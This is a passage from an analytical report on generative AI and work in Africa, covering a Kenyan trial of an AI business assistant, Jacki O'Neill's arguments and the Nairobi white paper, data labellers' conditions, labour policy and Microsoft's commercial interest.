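The average combined different results for weaker and stronger businesses. Among owners whose businesses had performed below the median before the trial, those with the assistant did nearly 10% worse than those without it. Among owners above the median, the assistant may have raised performance by more than 15%. In their online appendix, Otis and colleagues adjust for testing several outcomes and report p-values of 0.02 for the loss and 0.09 for the gain, so only the loss is statistically significant at the usual threshold of 0.05. The difference between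 the two groups is also significant, and the researchers had registered that comparison in advance.

Weaker and stronger owners asked similar questions and received similar advice, but acted on different parts of it. Among weaker owners, 39% of those without the assistant mentioned discounts or advertising when describing changes to their business, and the share was about 12 percentage points higher among those who had it. Stronger owners more often made changes specific to their trade, such as renting out gaming accessories in a cybercafe. Otis and colleagues conclude that the stronger owners were better at choosing among the suggestions. This explanation is less certain than the split itself, because it comes from exploratory analysis of what owners wrote. A struggling owner might also cut prices because that is the one suggestion that needs no money up front.

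There has apparently been no follow-up trial. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, an April 2026 article by the same researchers in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, draws lessons from the original data. They recommend giving the assistant more information about each business and setting tighter limits for weaker users. They also write that 80% of owners had never used generative AI, which conflicts with the appendix, where 36% used ChatGPT at least weekly. The discrepancy matters little for the result, since the researchers found no significant difference in effect between frequent users and everyone else.

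### Who gains

The trial assigned access to an assistant at random, so it can show whether access changed what a business earned, which interviews cannot do. The consultant who saves 80 minutes a task might have used the time to take on more clients or to go home early. Either would be a gain, but only the extra clients would show up in revenue. However, the trial did not record how long owners spent checking or rewriting, and its results would not have revealed the dead links or the missing court case.

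The two studies also covered different uses of AI. Most of the interviewees wanted drafts of work that a client would see. The owners in the trial wanted advice, and they could cut prices without approval from anyone outside the business. Release work might not have helped them much, since cutting prices is a reasonable idea that suits some shops and ruins the margins of others. An owner can't look it up as they could a false claim.

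This difference may explain why the trial contradicts earlier workplace experiments, in which weaker workers gained the most. People in those experiments had a narrow task, such as writing a press release, and could use most of what the AI produced. A dyslexic sales lead in the interviews said that ChatGPT made it possible to send clients emails in very good English. That fits the earlier pattern, although it is one person's account. A business owner could plausibly gain from using AI to write to customers but lose from using it to set prices.

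Newer models would probably give better advice than GPT-4 did in 2023. But the assistant in the trial had only the information owners put in their messages, so a newer model used the same way still couldn't account for a shop's margins if the owner didn't mention them.

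## Who gains from automation, and what O'Neill says AI should do

O'Neill thinks AI can improve work in Africa but does not expect workers to benefit automatically. She made this case in her own name mostly in 2024, in a newspaper article, two podcast interviews and a talk. *AI and the Future of Work in Africa*, the white paper from a November 2023 workshop in Nairobi, discusses the same issues at greater length. It has more than 70 authors, and different groups wrote its four main chapters, so the chapters can't be taken as her personal views. She probably helped write the introduction, because several of its sentences match her 2024 *Keynote* to the Microsoft Research Forum almost word for word.

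Her theme has apparently stayed the same since. She opened a Nairobi seminar in April 2025 with remarks on building globally equitable AI, which was also the subject of the keynote (Ochieng, Wamburu and colleagues, *AI for Africa's Future*, 2025).

### Jobs lost and jobs created

In *Navigating AI revolution to advance Africa's labour landscape* (2024), an opinion article for a Kenyan newspaper, O'Neill says AI could displace routine clerical work in Africa, which has the world's youngest population. She also expects it to create work. People with fewer routine tasks could do more creative and valuable work, and employers would need AI specialists, data scientists and technicians.

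The clerks who lose their jobs may not get the new ones. According to the white paper, 7 to 23% of young Africans are in tertiary education, and only half of African countries teach computer skills in school, compared with 85% of countries worldwide. O'Neill proposes more science and technology education and more retraining, which will help only if there are jobs for the people trained.

Her list of new jobs leaves out data work, such as labelling the text and images that train AI, although Kenya has become a regional hub for it. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) reports an anonymous survey of 134 Kenyan data workers. About 90% labelled data, half moderated content and 39% cleaned data, and many did several of these jobs. Women generally reported lower monthly salaries than men, but also shorter hours and less experience, so the survey does not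 establish unequal pay for the same work.

AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya's Content Moderators* includes the account of a worker it calls Lawrence, who had to complete more tasks an hour and meet higher accuracy targets, even when the material was disturbing. His bonuses, schedules and contract renewals depended heavily on automated scores, so a small drop could threaten his income. Researchers call such arrangements a "regime of entrapment", in which the promise of "jobs of the future" draws people into work that traps them.

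Lawrence's account is hard to reconcile with O'Neill's argument on ACM ByteCast that if you make work better for workers, they will be happier and do better work, and "everybody wins". She may be right about a nurse or a skilled print-shop operator. But an outsourcing firm can profit from higher quotas as long as it can easily replace the people who burn out, and Kenya has many people looking for work.

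### Informal workers as users

O'Neill also writes in the article about people who use AI in their own businesses. Because the tools are easy to use, she argues, they could bring "further positive worker-driven transformation" to the informal sector, where the pandemic had already led many people to start using digital tools on their phones. In Microsoft Research's *What's Your Story* (2024), she explained that many small businesses don't employ an accountant or a designer but could now have one "in their pocket".

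If a business has never hired a designer, a chatbot that makes its posters does not put anyone there out of work. It could still take work from freelancers the business might have hired occasionally. According to the white paper's chapter on workers, generative AI in advertising has already hurt some local creators.

The keynote describes three things people need before a technology helps them: access to it, the skill to use it, and the ability to get the results they want from it. Conversational AI helps mainly by reducing the skill needed. Access remains a problem, and the white paper cites an estimate that 348 million people in Africa have no internet-enabled phone. Its contributors expect generative AI to spread first in the formal and semi-formal sectors, and to be of limited use for now in construction, farming and other mostly physical work, which many informal workers do.

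O'Neill has been inconsistent about results. She told ACM ByteCast in February 2024 that small businesses were finding "massive productivity gains", but said in the keynote that it was too early to be definitive about outcomes. The evidence better supports the keynote, because the gains she described on ByteCast were users' own estimates and the randomised trial in Kenya found no average gain in revenue or profit.

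### How far the gig-economy comparison goes

O'Neill warns in the article that digital platforms and AI "can result in centralisation" and do not necessarily benefit workers, as the gig economy has shown. In the Indian studies, Ola had power over rickshaw drivers because it stood between them and their customers. General-purpose AI tools do not stand between workers and customers in this way. A lawyer who drafts a letter with ChatGPT still has their own clients and sets their own fees. They can also switch to another tool, as many of the Kenyan and Nigerian interviewees did.

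A business can still come to depend on such a tool. According to the white paper, some small businesses already feel compelled to use AI to keep up with competitors who use it. They are in a similar position to the Bengaluru drivers of 2018, who stayed with Ola because their customers had moved there. If an AI company raised its prices or withdrew its free version, these businesses might have to accept the change, though they have more companies to choose from than the drivers did.

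The comparison fits best when an employer or platform builds AI into the system that manages the work, as with Lawrence's scores, but it could come to fit chatbots too. In the keynote, O'Neill looks forward to people finding and creating things by talking to a computer, without opening separate apps. That would be convenient for a trader with only a phone. But if customers also asked the assistant to find them a tailor, the company behind it would decide which tailors they heard about.

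Gig work in Kenya is also more varied than the warning implies. *Livelihood Sustainability in the Age of Digital Platforms*, a University of Waterloo dissertation, is a mixed-methods study of 52 Kenyan platform workers that focuses on online freelancing. It places their experiences on a continuum from opportunity to precarity. Their work often falls short of the usual standards for a decent job, but the study also documents autonomy, resilience and access to opportunities that matter in a country with few formal jobs. It also explains why many workers find seemingly menial tasks meaningful. A sample of 52 is too small to show how many Kenyan freelancers are at either end of the continuum, and people can find badly paid tasks meaningful.

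### Two races to the bottom

The white paper uses the phrase "race to the bottom" for two different problems, one of which is automation. According to the executive summary, using AI to automate work, instead of improving the work and supporting workers' creativity, will "inevitably" lead to such a race. The chapter on workers also recommends improving work over automating it, but without the word "inevitably". Neither passage explains why automation must lead to a race to the bottom.

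The chapter on jobs applies the phrase to labour standards. Data work can move anywhere with an internet connection, so if Kenya raises the minimum pay for labelling images, a client can send the images to a country with weaker protections. Governments that fear losing the work therefore have a reason to keep standards low, even if AI automates nothing.

The claim about automation is too strong. According to the white paper's own chapter on the economy, AI is likely to raise productivity most in capital-intensive sectors and wherever routine tasks are easy to automate. O'Neill also favours automating some tasks. She told ACM ByteCast that nurses in India had asked to spend less time on documentation and more on nursing, and that speech technology might make this possible. She objects to automation that removes the people others rely on. Her example was the plan to close staffed ticket offices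 at British railway stations, which would be hardest on disabled and elderly passengers and would also deprive everyone else of a small daily conversation.

She and the chapter on workers seem to share the view that workers should help decide how AI is used. The chapter proposes that AI should help with tasks that workers choose, and that workers should negotiate its use through unions and works councils or, in the informal sector, through collectives. It adds that people do not necessarily want to be creative or challenged all day, a useful correction to the common promise that AI will leave us only the interesting work.

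The executive summary also recommends "job creation over efficiency" in the informal sector. The chapter it summarises is milder and rejects only "mere efficiency". The milder version makes more sense, because efficiency can destroy jobs or create them. Suppose five tailors each make 25% more clothes with better tools. If sales stay the same, four tailors can do the work and one loses their job. If lower prices raise sales by 50%, the workshop needs six tailors. The outcome depends on how much sales grow when prices fall, which the white paper does not estimate for any trade.

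### Dependence on foreign firms

In one of the white paper's scenarios, only the largest firms, most of them in the Global North, use AI intensively in their core business. They become more productive and outgrow competitors elsewhere. If building models also stays expensive, African countries depend more on foreign firms for the technology. The contributors link this to "technological neo-colonialism" and AI sweatshops, and another chapter raises the concern that data will be the next raw material that others extract from Africa without fair payment.

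This dependence would affect the everyday work of small firms. The white paper notes that they are the least able to pay for AI and tend to keep confidential information out of the free versions because they don't know whether companies will train future models on it. A firm that can't afford the paid version then has to do some of its most valuable work without AI.

In the alternative scenario, African AI companies flourish with the right policies, data, computing power and investment. To achieve this, the chapter recommends regulation, digital infrastructure and education in general terms. It proposes no specific competition measures, such as rules making it easier for businesses to move their data between AI companies. More connectivity and training could just as easily bring the foreign firms more customers.

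### Has the impact been delayed?

The white paper cites a forecast, based on International Monetary Fund (IMF) research, that generative AI will have a "delayed impact" on African economies. The IMF's researchers estimated how many people work in occupations that AI could affect. This exposure was lower in the emerging markets they studied, Brazil and South Africa, and tends to be even lower where more people work in farming and the informal sector.

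Its contributors had doubts about this. Most such studies cover South Africa or no African country at all, and averages hide differences by gender, age, education and location. Anyone with a phone and data can use a chatbot, so the disruption could be greater than predicted. It would probably be uneven, with small businesses in big cities more likely to take up the tools than those elsewhere. The contributors also pointed out that the exposed professional jobs are often the ones young Africans hope to get.

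By late 2026, nobody had confirmed or refuted the forecast for whole economies. *AI, Employment and Economic Inclusion in Africa*, a webinar by the South African policy institute SAIIA, still discusses labour displacement as something that could happen. The losses may be delayed, or they may have occurred without anyone measuring them. The forecast also gives no date, so it is hard to say when it would have failed.

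Some Kenyans felt the impact early. Edwin Mwaura, whom WageIndicator interviewed for *Life After Meta* (2026), has labelled data for eight years, mostly for outsourcing companies that serve large technology firms. He was therefore working in the AI industry well before ChatGPT came out.

The argument for a delay is also weak for online freelancers, because their risk depends on how fast their clients adopt AI, and many of those clients are abroad. A Kenyan who writes product descriptions for an American shop could lose the work even if no business in Kenya ever used AI. The Waterloo dissertation includes a model that assesses the effect of generative AI on four freelance occupations by breaking work into tasks. The model's validation is at an early stage, however, and it assesses which tasks AI can do without measuring who has lost work. Records of freelancers' earnings by occupation, before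 and after 2022, would be a better test.

### Rules, and whom they would cover

O'Neill ends the article by calling on African policymakers to protect workers' rights, ensure fair pay and provide safety nets. DING's *A call to action from civil society's frontlines* finds that Kenya lacks clear rules for digital labour, job security and social protection, and that politicians who promote digital work have often been silent about its risks. The Waterloo dissertation also recommends extending labour protections to freelancers and adapting safety nets to them.

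These measures would not reach all workers equally. A labour inspector can visit the outsourcing company that employs a data worker, but a freelancer's clients may be in ten countries, and a woman who sells vegetables and writes her adverts with a chatbot has no employer. Pay rules would not help her, but health insurance or income support that did not depend on a job would. The white paper goes further than O'Neill's article by mentioning a basic income as one possibility.

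The white paper's chapter on jobs proposes global standards and coordination between African governments to stop data work from moving to wherever it is cheapest. It also recommends that large companies write the Fairwork AI Principles, a voluntary set of labour standards, into their contracts with suppliers. It cites evidence that this approach has raised standards at companies that commit to it, but Mark Graham co-wrote both that research and the white paper, so the evidence is not fully independent. A voluntary scheme also leaves out companies that decline to join, which may well be the worst employers.

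Kenyan workers have started doing something similar themselves. Joan Kinyua, a former data labeller and the founding president of the Data Labelers Association of Kenya, helped develop the country's first model contract and voluntary code of conduct for AI data workers, according to the biography for Kinyua's 2025 talk *Building Ethical AI from the Ground Up*.

### Microsoft's interest

An obvious objection is that a company selling AI is helping to decide what Africans should want from it. O'Neill is open about the commercial interest. In *What's Your Story* she said she would "love to help in growing Microsoft's market in Africa", though she did not see this as the lab's only measure of success. One of her researchers trained a Microsoft team that introduced AI models to small businesses in Kenya, and her lab then planned to study how those businesses used them.

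Microsoft also has reasons to care about policy in the region. Whitehead (2026), in *Microsoft Names Angela Nganga East Africa Lead*, reports that Nganga, the new head of its East African business, has a background in government relations and public policy. Nganga also takes over what the headline calls the company's "most stalled African project".

Kinyua is the most direct of the named critics, but she criticises large technology companies in general, not O'Neill or the white paper specifically. In an interview for AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* (2026), she argues that these companies treat data work as entry-level or temporary and assume that this justifies exploiting people, and that politicians who want foreign investment often accept this. She calls for transparency, basic rights and fair pay, and describes workers who name and shame companies and organise across borders where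 the law has failed them.

The white paper's contributors make much of the same criticism. They describe "deplorable working conditions" among data annotators and warn that the AI industry is likely to repeat extractive labour practices. They also cite a Time investigation into OpenAI's use of Kenyan workers paid less than two dollars an hour, although Microsoft was OpenAI's main investor.

The white paper's authorship is also broader than the publicity suggests. Techeconomy's *Microsoft's Whitepaper Details How AI will Power Future of Work* credits only Microsoft in its headline, and *Jacki O'Neill*, her Microsoft Research staff profile, says she "led" the paper with the African Union and Oxford University. Only two of the eight people on the organising committee came from Microsoft. The others included representatives of the University of Pretoria, the Mastercard Foundation and NEPAD, the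 African Union's development agency.

If Microsoft influenced the white paper, this is more likely to show in which recommendations are easy for the company to accept. Better internet connections and training in AI would bring it more customers, and governments would pay for much of both. Paying Africans for the data in AI models, or holding suppliers to higher labour standards, would cost AI companies money. The white paper supports all of these, but its closing summary puts infrastructure and education first and does not mention payment for data. Microsoft could adopt the supplier standards without waiting for any government, so its contracts for data work would be good evidence of how seriously it takes the advice.
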